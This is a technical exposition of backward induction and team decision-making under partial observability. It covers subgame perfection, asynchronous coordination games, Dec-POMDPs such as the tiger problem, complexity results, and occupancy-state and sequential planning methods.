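When payoffs differ, a subgame perfect equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another outcome would. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Apt and Simon also draw this game as a tree in which player 1 moves first. Player 2 does better by defecting after either move, so player 1 defects as well, and both get 1 when they could have had 2. The proof of optimality fails at the node where player 1 has cooperated, because player 2's best choice there gives player 1 a payoff of 0, while the maximum for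 player 1 at that node is 2.

Ties cause trouble for a similar reason. In the Ultimatum game, player 1 demands a percentage of some good, and player 2 either accepts what is left or rejects the division, in which case both get nothing. If player 1 demands 100 per cent, player 2 gets nothing either way. Apt and Simon show that player 1 demands 100 per cent if player 2 would accept it, and 99 per cent otherwise. The effect is larger when the possible demands are further apart. If player 1 could demand only 100 or 50 per cent, the way player 2 broke the tie would determine which player got half of the good.

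In a team, when one player is indifferent between two moves, everyone else is too, so how that player breaks the tie doesn't affect the value. The players need no agreement about ties, provided they move in turn. If door B were widened until it was also worth 10, player 1 could choose either door, because player 2 would see the choice and follow. The workers in the earlier example needed a convention about ties because they solved the problem separately and then acted at the same moment.

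### What the calculation costs

The procedure visits each node once and does one addition or comparison per branch. A tree with $N$ nodes has $N-1$ branches, so the work is proportional to the size of the tree. Apt and Simon point out that the subtrees below a node don't affect each other, so separate processors can solve them in parallel.

The size of the tree is the main limit on backward induction. Suppose $n$ players have $|U|$ actions each and every joint action can lead to any of $|S|$ states. Each stage multiplies the number of paths by $|U|^n|S|$, so $T$ stages give $(|U|^n|S|)^T$ leaves. With two players, two actions each and two possible next states, the tree has $8^{10}$, or about 1.07 billion, leaves after ten stages. Checking every joint policy would take far more computation, because that tree has about 460 million decision nodes with two options each, and hence 2 to the power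 of 460 million policies.

If the players see the state, merging the nodes that share a state and a stage removes most of this growth. Each state then needs one node for player 1 and two for player 2 at each stage, so ten stages with two states need at most 60 decision nodes.

### Problems with no last move

A team that goes on for ever has no last decision to start from. The usual remedy is to discount, so that a reward $t$ stages ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ times its size, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The Bellman equation becomes

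$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big],$$

with the same unknown function on both sides. If rewards are bounded, it has exactly one bounded solution. Suppose $V$ and $W$ both solve it, and let $d$ be the largest gap between them at any state. For each action, the two right-hand sides differ by at most $\gamma d$, and taking the maximum over actions can't widen the gap. Hence $d\le\gamma d$, which forces $d$ to be zero. (Unbounded solutions can exist: if all rewards are zero and the states are the nodes of an endless tree, giving every node at depth $t$ the value $\gamma^{-t}$ also satisfies the equation.)

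Every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinite tree also has the optimal values. The player moving at any node could choose a different child for that one move, so the equilibrium's value at the node must equal the maximum over the children. The equilibrium's values therefore solve the Bellman equation. They are bounded, because the discounted sum of bounded rewards is bounded, so they must be the optimal values. When the players take several turns within a stage, the gap shrinks once per stage instead of once per turn, and the argument still holds.

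Discounting makes the distant future unimportant, a property that game theorists call *continuity at infinity*. For any margin, there is a number of moves after which later play cannot change the payoff by more than that margin. Without this property, the guarantee can fail. Suppose two players alternate forever between choosing Left or Right, and the team earns 1 if every move is Right and 0 otherwise. If both players' strategies are to always choose Left, neither can gain by changing strategy at any point, because the other player's next Left makes the payoff 0 anyway. This pair of strategies is therefore subgame perfect, but it earns the team 0, when always choosing Right would earn 1.

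Checking choices one at a time also becomes less reliable when there are infinitely many of them. Ray (2006), in *An Infinite Extensive Form*, gives an example in which one person chooses $a$ or $b$ at every date and earns 1 by choosing $a$ infinitely often. If the person always chooses $b$, changing any single choice leaves the payoff at 0, but changing all of them raises it to 1.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015) construct a team version in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?* Two players with identical payoffs take turns to stop or continue. Stopping at move $w$ pays both $1/w$ if $w$ is even and $-1/w$ if it is odd, and never stopping pays both 1. Player 1 moves at the odd numbers and always continues, while player 2 always stops. Each choice is the best one given all the others. Player 1 would get a negative payoff by stopping, and player 2 would get 1/4 instead of 1/2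 by waiting one more turn at move 2. But if player 2 always continues, both get 1.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that, in games without chance moves, backward induction and subgame perfection coincide under a condition weaker than continuity at infinity. Roughly, an endless play must not be worth more, by a fixed amount, than plays that follow it for longer and longer before leaving it. Their endless game violates this condition because stopping very late yields almost nothing, while never stopping yields 1. We can apply the theorem to a team by treating it as a single planner who makes all the moves. For that planner, subgame perfection means optimality from every node, so under this condition any joint policy that passes the backward-induction test at each node is optimal.

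### Players who revise their choices in turn

Economists came to these questions through repeated games. If the piano workers do the job every day and always choose simultaneously, then both pulling toward B forever is subgame perfect at every discount factor, because neither can lead the other to door A. In *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (1996; published in *Econometrica* in 1997), Lagunoff and Matsui asked what changes if the players take turns revising their choices.

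In their basic model, two players with a common payoff choose actions simultaneously in period 0. After that, player 1 can revise in odd periods and player 2 in even ones, and the team receives a payoff in every period. Their first theorem is that, for any discount factor $\delta$ strictly between 0 and 1, once the current pair of actions is the best pair, every subgame-perfect equilibrium yields the best payoff from then on. Their other main theorem requires patient players. For any margin, there is a threshold below 1 such that, if $\delta$ exceeds it, every subgame-perfect equilibrium comes within that margin of the best payoff after any history, and play reaches the best pair in a finite number of periods.

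In the piano example, if both workers are at door B, switching to door A gives them 0 for one period and 10 in every later period. On a per-period scale, switching is worth $10\delta$ and staying is worth 6, so switching is better only if the workers are patient enough that $\delta$ is above 0.6. Below 0.6, choosing B at the start and staying there is an equilibrium worth 6. This is consistent with the uniqueness of the Bellman solution, because from period 1 onward, staying at B is the best the workers can do from where they are. The loss comes from period 0, when they choose without seeing each other's choice. If they took turns at the start as well, they would go to door A at any discount factor.

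The results extend to any finite number of players and to random revision times, as long as every player keeps getting turns and no two players revise at once. Lagunoff and Matsui use retaliation to explain the contrast with ordinary repeated games. A player could punish a teammate for moving to the better action, but the punishment would reduce the punisher's own payoff by exactly the same amount.

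They also warn that the argument fails if players care about their long-run average payoff instead of a discounted sum. Suppose both piano workers return to B whenever they can, whatever has happened. A worker who finds the team at door A could stay one more period and collect another 10. That is a reason to stay under discounting, but it makes no difference to a long-run average. Always returning to B is then subgame perfect and worth 6.

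Takahashi (2005), in *Infinite horizon common interest games with perfect information*, allows players' payoffs to differ a little. In a *K-coordination game*, a player can reduce the others' payoffs by at most $K$ times the player's own loss. The game *tapers off* if the largest variation in payoffs remaining after $t$ periods of an efficient history shrinks to zero faster than $K^{-t}$. Takahashi proves that if a K-coordination game with perfect information tapers off, every subgame-perfect outcome is efficient.

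With a common payoff, $K$ is 1, and the condition requires only that the variation shrink to zero. At each point on the optimal path, the mover could stay on the path, so the team's shortfall from the optimum there is no larger than its shortfall one step later, and therefore no larger than its shortfall any number of steps later. If the shortfalls shrink to zero far along the path, the one at the start must be zero. When $K$ is above 1, a shortfall can grow by a factor of $K$ at each step back, so the variation has to shrink faster than $K^{-t}$.

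Under ordinary discounting, the variation shrinks like $\delta^t$, so Takahashi's condition holds if $\delta$ is below $1/K$. Patience helped the piano workers, but it can therefore do harm once interests diverge. Lagunoff and Matsui reach a similar conclusion from a 1995 theorem by Prajit Dutta. Unless the players' payoffs move together exactly, as they do in a team, sufficiently patient players who take turns can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on them.

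In *common-interest games*, all players agree on the best outcome but may rank the others differently. Dutta (2012) proves in *Coordination need not be a problem* that if players move asynchronously over a finite horizon, the best outcome is the only subgame-perfect one. Over an infinite horizon, asynchronous moves are not enough. For two patient players, *On Asynchronicity of Moves and Coordination* (2015) also requires the best equilibrium to be *risk dominant*. In a symmetric game with two actions, this means that the equilibrium action has the higher expected payoff for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. Suppose two hunters get 9 each if both hunt a stag and 7 each if both hunt hares, while a lone stag hunter gets 0 and the other hunter 8. With that belief, a hunter expects 4.5 from hunting the stag and 7.5 from hunting hares, so the condition fails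 even though both hunters prefer catching the stag together. A team with a common payoff avoids this problem because one player cannot get 0 while the other gets 8.

### When somebody leaves the plan

A well-known objection to backward induction concerns what players should believe after an unexpected move. In the centipede game, backward induction has the first player stop at once, expecting the second player to stop next. If the first player continues instead, the second player has seen a move that backward induction ruled out, and it is unclear why the second player should keep using the same theory to predict the first player's behaviour.

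Apt and Simon recount the dispute. Robert Aumann proved that if all players are rational and this is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), they play the backward-induction outcome, provided there are no relevant ties. Robert Stalnaker objected that Aumann's notion of rationality involves choices at nodes the players know they will never reach, and built a model in which common knowledge of rationality doesn't lead to that outcome. Joseph Halpern traced the difference to what a player would believe on reaching such a node. He added to Aumann's model a rule that picks, for every node, the nearest situation in which play reaches it. Stalnaker's players must be rational in that situation.

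The objection is much weaker when the players share a common payoff. Suppose each player expects the others to follow the optimal plan for as long as nobody departs from it. A player considering a departure doesn't need to predict how the others would react, because the plan's value is a maximum over all joint policies, which include every possible reaction, so no reaction could lead to a higher payoff. In the centipede game, by contrast, the first player does better by continuing if the second will continue too, so the first player's choice depends on predicting the second's. And if a planner gives the players a common-payoff plan in advance, they don't have to deduce it from each other's rationality.

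The objection still applies to the instructions for what to do after a mistake. Suppose player 1 has mistakenly chosen B, and player 2 can either finish the job alone for a payoff of 6 or rely on player 1's next move, which yields 8 if player 1 gets it right and 0 otherwise. Under backward induction, player 2 relies on player 1, since 8 is more than 6. This is the better choice only if player 1 gets the next move right with a probability of at least ¾, and the earlier mistake may be a reason to doubt that. A planner who can estimate how often players make mistakes, and how much one mistake raises the chance of another, can add the mistakes to the tree as chance nodes and run backward induction again.

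## What private information does to the tree

Backward induction reliably finds a team's best plan only if whoever moves knows the whole path to their node. Members of real teams usually see different things and can't always share what they see, so each must act on a private record of what they have seen and done.

The standard model of such a team is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2016), in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, illustrate it with a problem about a tiger. Two players stand in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. At each stage, each player listens, opens the left door or opens the right door. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other, and neither can pass on what they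 heard. Whenever somebody opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the game continues. The team's reward depends on both actions:

| | Player 2 listens | Player 2 opens treasure door | Player 2 opens tiger door |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 listens** | −2 | 9 | −101 |
| **Player 1 opens treasure door** | 9 | 20 | −100 |
| **Player 1 opens tiger door** | −101 | −100 | −50 |

A general Dec-POMDP has $n$ players and $T$ stages. We write $x$ for the hidden state and $u$ for an action, because a planner will soon need the letters $s$ and $a$. Superscripts mark players and subscripts mark stages. The model consists of:

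- a finite set $X$ of hidden states, with a probability for each at the start;
- a finite set $U^i$ of actions and a finite set $Z^i$ of observations for each player $i$;
- the probability $p(y,z\mid x,u)$ that the joint action $u=(u^1,\dots,u^n)$ in state $x$ leads to state $y$ and produces the observations $z=(z^1,\dots,z^n)$, of which player $i$ sees only $z^i$;
- a shared reward $r(x,u)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, which is 1 if later rewards count in full.

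The players don't see the rewards during play, because a reward could reveal something about the state. In the tiger problem, for example, they don't notice when the tiger attacks them.

Player $i$'s *private history* at stage $t$ is everything that player has done and observed,

$$o^i_t=(u^i_0,z^i_1,\dots,u^i_{t-1},z^i_t),$$

and a decision rule $a^i_t$ gives an action for every such history. A joint decision rule $a_t$ has one rule per player, and a joint policy has one joint decision rule per stage. As Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008) prove in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, some optimal joint policy uses no randomisation.

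Keeping observations private can greatly reduce the players' payoff. Suppose the tiger problem lasts two stages and both players listen first. If they could pool what they heard, they would open a door when the sounds agreed and listen again otherwise, for an average second-stage payoff of 12.8. Without pooling, their best choice is to listen again, which gives a payoff of −2. If each player instead opens the door opposite the sound, they choose different doors about a quarter of the time, and the average payoff falls to −12.2.

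With a single player, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The player can replace the history with a *belief*, the probability of each hidden state given that history, and apply the Bellman equation to beliefs. With several players, computing this belief would require every player's actions and observations, and no player has all of this information during play.

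### Where backward induction gets stuck

*Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small gambling game. Alice and Bob pay $2 to play, and the dealer tosses a fair coin. On heads, the dealer hides $3 under the right-hand hat. On tails, the dealer hides it under the left-hand hat and lets Alice withdraw and get the $2 back. Unless Alice withdraws, Bob guesses a hat without knowing how the coin fell or whether Alice had a choice. A correct guess earns the team a net $1, and a wrong guess loses $2.

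Bob's information set has two nodes. The right hat is best at one (heads) and the left hat at the other (tails, and Alice stayed). To choose between them, Bob needs to know how likely each node is, which depends on Alice's rule. But Alice moves before Bob, so backward induction has not yet reached Alice's decision. Starting with Alice doesn't help, because Alice should stay if Bob will guess left and withdraw if Bob will guess right.

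| | Bob guesses left | Bob guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays on tails** | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| **Alice withdraws on tails** | −1.00 | 0.50 |

If Alice always withdraws on tails, Bob can infer heads whenever he is asked to guess, and the team gains 50 cents on average.

The same circularity appears in longer problems. We need the best decision rules for the next stage to value an action at the current one. Finding those rules requires the probability of each joint history at the next stage, which depends on the rules for all earlier stages. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the optimal value of a joint action after a given joint history is undefined unless we specify the earlier rules, except at the last stage.

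The table also contains a bad equilibrium. If Alice stays and Bob guesses left, the team loses 50 cents on average, yet neither player can improve the result alone. The average is the same if Bob guesses right instead of left, and worse if Alice withdraws. Subgame perfection would exclude an equilibrium like this in a game with perfect information, but it excludes nothing here because a subgame starting at Alice's node would split Bob's information set. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that a Dec-POMDP's tree generally has no proper subgames, since players never learn exactly what the others observed. Every Nash equilibrium is then trivially subgame-perfect.

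Improving one player's policy at a time can therefore leave the team stuck with a suboptimal joint policy, as it did with the piano. One such method, joint equilibrium-based search for policies, solves each player's POMDP in turn. The hidden state of each POMDP has to include the other players' histories, because their future actions depend on those histories.

### One player with a bad memory

Suppose one person plays both parts of the hat game. After tails, this person knows where the money is and decides whether to stay. By the time they guess, they have forgotten how the coin landed and whether they made a decision. Game theorists call this *imperfect recall*. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) defines a player as having *perfect recall* if all nodes in any one of the player's information sets follow the same history of that player's information sets and actions. Alice and Bob each have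 perfect recall, but the single player who replaces them does not.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) applies this correspondence to teams that face an opponent, treating the team and the forgetful player as the same problem. A Dec-POMDP rules out one kind of forgetting, *absent-mindedness*, in which a player can't tell whether they have been at the same decision before. Team members always know what stage it is and which player they are.

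The comparison also explains why a common payoff is not enough to make planning easy. Alice and Bob want the same thing, just as a forgetful person and their later self do, but in both cases the later decision-maker lacks information that the earlier one had.

### How hard the problem becomes

*On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games with Common Payoffs* (Chu and Halpern, 2001) studies games that are close to the smallest in which this difficulty can occur. Chance moves once, then each of two players makes an observation and a single move. Deciding whether some joint strategy reaches a given expected payoff is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of nodes in the tree.

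Their proof turns 3SAT, a well-known logic puzzle, into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether one assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three terms, such as "$p$ or not-$q$ or $r$". In the game, chance picks a clause and one of its terms. Player 1 sees only the variable in that term and answers true or false. Player 2 sees only the clause and picks one of its terms. The team earns 3 if player 2 picks the same term as chance and player 1's answer makes it true, and nothing otherwise. Player 2 matches chance one time in three, so the team can earn at most 1 on average. It averages exactly 1 only if player 1's answers satisfy every clause and player 2 always picks a true term. Deciding whether the team can average 1 therefore solves the puzzle.

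The optimum is easy to find without the chance move, because the players can head for the leaf with the highest payoff. It is also easy to find with only one player or with perfect information. But the problem stays hard even if every observation leaves a player with at most three possible situations to consider, and Chu and Halpern add that getting within a fixed fraction of the optimum is hard too.

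Control theorists had already found similar results. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1982), in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, asked whether two agents who can't communicate can always reach compatible decisions. This can be determined in polynomial time if each agent has two options, but the problem is NP-complete if one of them has three or more. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, showed that minimising a team's expected cost over one stage is NP-hard, even if each agent has two options and every cost is 0 or 1. So even when it is easy to check whether a team can avoid all mistakes, it can be hard to work out how to make as few as possible.

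In one of Tsitsiklis and Athans's examples, two sensors each send a one-bit message to a centre, which then decides between two hypotheses. If the sensors' readings are independent given the hypothesis, each sensor can use a threshold rule, and a sensor with $N$ possible readings has only $N+1$ rules worth considering. Without independence, the problem is NP-complete, even when someone who saw both readings would never make a mistake. In those cases, the difficulty comes entirely from splitting up the information. They trace this difficulty to the lack of any simple test for whether mutual best responses are also the team's optimum. They also find easier cases. For instance, if one of two players can always infer the other's observation, a polynomial algorithm can determine whether compatible decisions exist.

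For problems with many stages, *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) shows that the finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is hard for NEXP, the class of problems for which checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. An earlier version of the paper proves that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more players. P and NEXP are known to differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, even if P equals NP. The earlier version left open the case of two players whose observations together reveal the state, and the later one shows that this case is also hard for NEXP.

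Chu and Halpern measure a problem's size by the number of nodes in the tree, whereas Bernstein and colleagues measure it by the length of the list of probabilities and rewards, which can be exponentially shorter than the tree it describes. Planning for one player with partial observations is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the step up from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief, and notes that a channel making all observations public would bring the problem back down to PSPACE. Over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP.

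### A planner who chooses rules

The circularity in the hat game disappears if one planner chooses both players' rules before the coin toss. The planner doesn't know how the coin will fall, but does know which rules the players will follow. If Alice's rule is to withdraw on tails, Bob will guess only after heads, so the right hat is best and the team gains 50 cents. If her rule is to stay, the team loses 50 cents whichever hat Bob picks. The planner therefore tells Alice to withdraw on tails. This is backward induction on a new tree whose branches are decision rules instead of actions. The planner has perfect information in this tree because the planner made every earlier choice on the path.

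In a longer problem, the planner has to remember every rule chosen so far. Dibangoye and colleagues show that a summary is enough. The *occupancy state* $s_t$ gives the probability of each combination of hidden state and joint history:

$$s_t(x,o)=\Pr(x,o\mid \text{starting probabilities},\,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

After both players have listened once in the tiger problem, it looks like this:

| Player 1 heard, player 2 heard | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
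|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.361 | 0.011 |
| left, right | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| right, left | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| right, right | 0.011 | 0.361 |

The planner can fill in this table before anyone has heard anything. If the planner then chooses the joint decision rule $a_t$, the expected reward is an average over the table,

$$R(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{x,o}s_t(x,o)\,r\big(x,a_t(o)\big),$$

where $a_t(o)$ is the joint action that the players' separate rules produce. The next occupancy state follows by extending each history with an action and an observation:

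$$s_{t+1}\big(y,(o,u,z)\big)=\begin{cases}\sum_x s_t(x,o)\,p(y,z\mid x,u) & \text{if } u=a_t(o),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Neither formula uses anything about the past except $s_t$, so the planner faces a Markov decision process whose states are occupancy states and whose actions are joint decision rules. If all players also see some public observation $w$, the planner can use it too, keeping only the histories that agree with $w$ and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. Writing $\rho(s,a,w)$ for the result, the Bellman equation is

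$$V_t(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_w \Pr(w\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}\big(\rho(s,a,w)\big)\Big],\qquad V_T(s)=0.$$

Without public observations, each choice of $a$ leads to exactly one next state. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the planner is an optimal joint policy for the team.

An occupancy state resembles a single player's belief, but it also covers what the players may have seen, and it grows at every stage. It is used only for planning. During play, each player looks up their own private history in the rule they were given, without needing the planner's probabilities.

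### What everybody knows

Control theorists reached the same construction by starting from the information that players share. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) imagine a coordinator who sees only the *common information*, what all the players know. For each player, the coordinator picks a *prescription*, a map from that player's private information to an action. The coordinator is a single decision-maker with partial observations, so it can plan by dynamic programming.

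In their opening example, two controllers both see one common bit. Each also sees a private bit and chooses one of two actions. A controller's strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits it might see, so each controller has $2^4=16$ strategies and there are 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator sees the common bit first and then only has to choose a prescription for each controller, which maps the private bit to an action. That leaves 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value of the common bit, or 32 in total.

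The method doesn't require a real coordinator or any messages. Since the prescriptions depend only on what everybody knows, each player can do the coordinator's calculation and get the same answer, as long as they all break ties the same way. Sokota notes that Dibangoye and colleagues developed their version independently. In their version, the planner knows only the current stage.

How much the coordinator gains depends on how much the players share. If they share everything, a prescription is just an action and the team is in effect one player. If they share nothing, the planner must fix the whole joint policy in advance. Many systems are in between. With *delayed sharing*, for example, each player learns the others' observations and actions a fixed number of stages later, which limits how much private information accumulates. Even so, in *A Novel Point-based Algorithm for Multi-agent Control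 Using the Common Information Approach*, Tang, Nayyar and Jain (2023) count $3^{14}$, or about 4.8 million, joint prescriptions for the tiger problem with a delay of one stage. With a third door, the number is $4^{26}$, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵.

### Straight lines and fixed continuations

There are infinitely many occupancy states, since probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so the planner can't apply the Bellman equation to each in turn. But the value function has a simple shape. Suppose the tiger problem is at its last stage, the players have heard nothing, and the tiger is on the left with probability $p$. The players earn −2 if both listen, $20-70p$ on average if both open the left door, and $70p-50$ on average if both open the right door. No other pair of actions does better than the best of these, so the value as a function of $p$ is the highest of three straight lines. It is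 best to open the left door if $p$ is below about 0.31, open the right door if it is above about 0.69, and listen in between.

In general, once a policy fixes all the rules from stage $t$ onward, the team's expected reward is a weighted sum with the probabilities $s_t(x,o)$ as weights, so it is linear in $s_t$. There are finitely many such policies, and $V_t$ is the maximum of their linear functions, so it is *piecewise linear and convex*. A policy worked out for one occupancy state also gives a lower bound on the value at every other.

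Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs*, use this property to separate the current stage from later ones. Fix the joint decision rules from stage $t+1$ onward, and let $\alpha_{t+1}(y,o')$ be the expected reward from following them when the hidden state is $y$ and the joint history is $o'$. The *fixed-continuation value* is

$$\beta_t(x,o,u)=r(x,u)+\gamma\sum_{y,z}p(y,z\mid x,u)\,\alpha_{t+1}\big(y,(o,u,z)\big).$$

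In words, it is the value of taking the joint action $u$ now, in state $x$ and with joint history $o$, and following the fixed rules afterwards. The value of a joint decision rule $a$ at occupancy state $s$ is then

$$Q_t(s,a)=\max_{\beta_t}\sum_{x,o}s(x,o)\,\beta_t\big(x,o,a(o)\big),$$

where the maximum is over the available continuations.

For example, suppose the tiger problem has three stages. Under the fixed rule for the last stage, a player who has heard the same side twice opens the opposite door, and any other player listens. Both players listened at the first stage, and the tiger is on the left. If both listen again, $\beta$ is 14.7 when both heard "left" the first time, −10.8 when they heard different sides, and −30.3 when both heard "right". These cases have probabilities 0.7225, 0.255 and 0.0225, so the average is about 7.2. (If the tiger is on the right, the figures are the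 same with "left" and "right" swapped.) Including the −2 from the first stage, the whole plan earns about 5.2, whereas listening three times earns −6.

Even with $\beta$ fixed, finding the best joint decision rule is still a one-stage team decision problem of a kind Tsitsiklis and Athans proved NP-hard. A player who has heard "left" must act the same way whatever the teammate heard, so one choice affects several terms of the sum, and the planner can't maximise each term separately.

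### The price in numbers

With 2 actions and 2 observations, a player's history can continue in 4 ways at every stage, which gives $4^3=64$ possible histories after three steps. A decision rule picks one of the two actions for each history, so the player has $2^{64}$ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) decision rules for that stage alone. Two such players have $2^{128}$ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) joint decision rules. The number of histories grows exponentially with time, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of histories, so a brute-force backup takes double-exponential time.

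Many of these rules differ only at histories that can't occur. As Oliehoek and colleagues point out, players who don't randomise can work out their past actions from their observations and their earlier rules, so their rules only have to cover sequences of observations.

| Steps taken | Histories | Decision rules | Observation sequences | Decision rules using only observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
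| 1 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 65,536 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 8 | 256 |
| 6 | 4,096 | about 10¹²³³ | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Leaving out the unreachable histories reduces the count after three steps to 256, but after six steps the count is again $2^{64}$. The planner can split this choice into smaller ones by choosing one player's decision rule at a time and, if each player knows everything their subordinates know, by choosing an action for each history separately.

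## Choosing one player's decision rule at a time

In the tiger problem, a player who has listened twice has heard one of four sequences of sounds. With three actions to choose from after each sequence, that player has 81 decision rules, and two such players have 6,561 joint decision rules. In *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, Peralez and colleagues have the central planner pick one player's rule and then the next player's, instead of searching through the pairs. The players still act at the same time.

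This loses nothing in principle, because at every occupancy state $s$

$$\max_{(a^1,\dots,a^n)}Q_t(s,a^1,\dots,a^n)=\max_{a^1}\cdots\max_{a^n}Q_t(s,a^1,\dots,a^n),$$

and the same holds for any other order of the players. The piano game used this identity for single actions, but there player 2 had to work out player 1's action from a state they both saw. With whole rules, player 2 needs only their own history during play. Only the planner has to know player 1's rule, so the method works whatever the players know about each other.

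### Turns within a stage

A problem with $n$ players and $T$ stages becomes one with $nT$ turns. As in the tree for a fully observed team, the reward and the move to the next state come on the last turn of each stage. The players also get their observations on that turn. On earlier turns, the model only adds each action to the hidden state. Peralez and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the converted problem is also optimal for the original.

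Partway through a stage, the planner has to keep track of the actions that the rules chosen so far will produce. The *sequential occupancy state* $s_t^i$ gives the probability of each combination of hidden state, joint history and actions of players 1 to $i$, given every rule chosen up to that point. It starts from the ordinary occupancy state, $s_t^0=s_t$, and choosing player $i$'s rule $a_t^i$ extends each entry by one action:

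$$s_t^i(x,o,u^1,\dots,u^i)=\begin{cases}s_t^{i-1}(x,o,u^1,\dots,u^{i-1}) & \text{if } u^i=a_t^i(o^i),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Once all $n$ players have a rule, the next stage begins at

$$s_{t+1}\big(y,(o,u,z)\big)=\sum_x s_t^n(x,o,u)\,p(y,z\mid x,u).$$

The planner still has perfect information, but each branch of the tree is now one player's decision rule, and the Bellman equation applies at each turn. The value function remains piecewise linear and convex.

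Game theorists have another way to turn simultaneous moves into a tree. In *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019) "unroll" a *factored-observation stochastic game*, a model that separates what each player sees privately from what everybody sees, into an extensive-form game. Conversely, they show that any extensive-form game with perfect recall can be produced this way if it is *timeable*, meaning roughly that every move can be given a date so that no player confuses moves with different dates. The approach also applies to teams, because a Dec-POMDP is a partially observable stochastic game with a common payoff, as noted in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*.

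But the branches in the tree of Kovařík and colleagues are actions. Player 2's nodes form an information set wherever player 2 can't tell what player 1 did, and backward induction can't proceed there, just as with Alice and Bob. The planner's tree has no such information sets, but it has far more branches.

### One history at a time

Suppose the planner has reached player $i$'s turn and holds everything after it fixed: the rules of players $i+1$ to $n$ for this stage, and everybody's rules for later stages. Let $\beta$ be the fixed-continuation value, now as a function of the hidden state, the joint history and the actions of players 1 to $i$. The best action for player $i$ after private history $o^i$ is then

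$$a^i(o^i)\in\arg\max_{u^i}\sum s_t^{i-1}(x,o,u^1,\dots,u^{i-1})\;\beta(x,o,u^1,\dots,u^{i-1},u^i),$$

where the sum runs over the hidden states, the other players' histories and the earlier players' actions. No term involves two different histories of player $i$, so the planner can settle each history separately. A joint backup doesn't allow this, because the best action after one of player 1's histories depends on what player 2 will do, which is still open.

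An example is the last stage of a three-stage tiger problem in which both players have listened twice. The planner has already chosen player 1's rule, which is to open the opposite door after hearing the tiger on the same side twice and to listen otherwise. The planner now chooses player 2's rule. No stage follows, so $\beta$ is just the reward. The table gives the team's average reward for each action player 2 can take after each history.

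| Player 2 has heard | Listen | Open left | Open right |
|---|---|---|---|
| left twice | 3.7 | −95.7 | 11.1 |
| each side once (in either order) | 3.7 | −42.3 | −42.3 |
| right twice | 3.7 | 11.1 | −95.7 |

Player 2 should follow the same rule as player 1, and the team earns about 9.2 on average at this stage. With four histories and three actions, the planner computes 12 averages, one for each combination of history and action, without listing the 81 rules. If several continuations are possible, the planner repeats the calculation for each and keeps the best result.

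### How far the cost falls

Peralez and colleagues say that the computation needed for a backup drops from double exponential to polynomial, but the horizon gets longer. The increase is modest, since seven players and ten stages make 70 turns. However, the computation is polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of stored continuations, both of which can be enormous.

With two players who each have two actions and two observations, there are about 1.1 trillion joint histories after ten steps. About a million remain if we leave out those that the players' own decision rules make impossible, but after 99 steps that number grows to about 4 × 10⁵⁹. Planning for 100 stages is therefore feasible only if the planner can merge most histories. Dibangoye and colleagues had already worked out conditions under which two private histories are equivalent.

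The double-exponential figure for the joint backup is also too high. In the appendix, Peralez and colleagues bound the number of joint decision rules by counting maps from *joint* histories to actions, which gives $2^{4096}$ for the two players above after three steps. Each player sees only a private history, so the true number is $2^{128}$. This number still grows double exponentially with time, but only exponentially with the number of players.

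The number of continuations matters more. On player 1's turn, the fixed continuation includes player 2's rule for the same stage. If the only stored continuation in the piano game has player 2 pulling toward B, the planner chooses door B, just as player-by-player rollout does. It can find the better door only if it has also stored a continuation in which player 2 pulls toward A. At the last stage of the tiger example, guaranteeing the best choice for player 1 could require one continuation for each of player 2's 81 rules, or 81 × 12 = 972 averages. That is fewer than 6,561 pairs, but the number of player 2's rules grows double exponentially with time. The nested maxima are exact, while a greedy step with few continuations takes little computation but isn't always exact.

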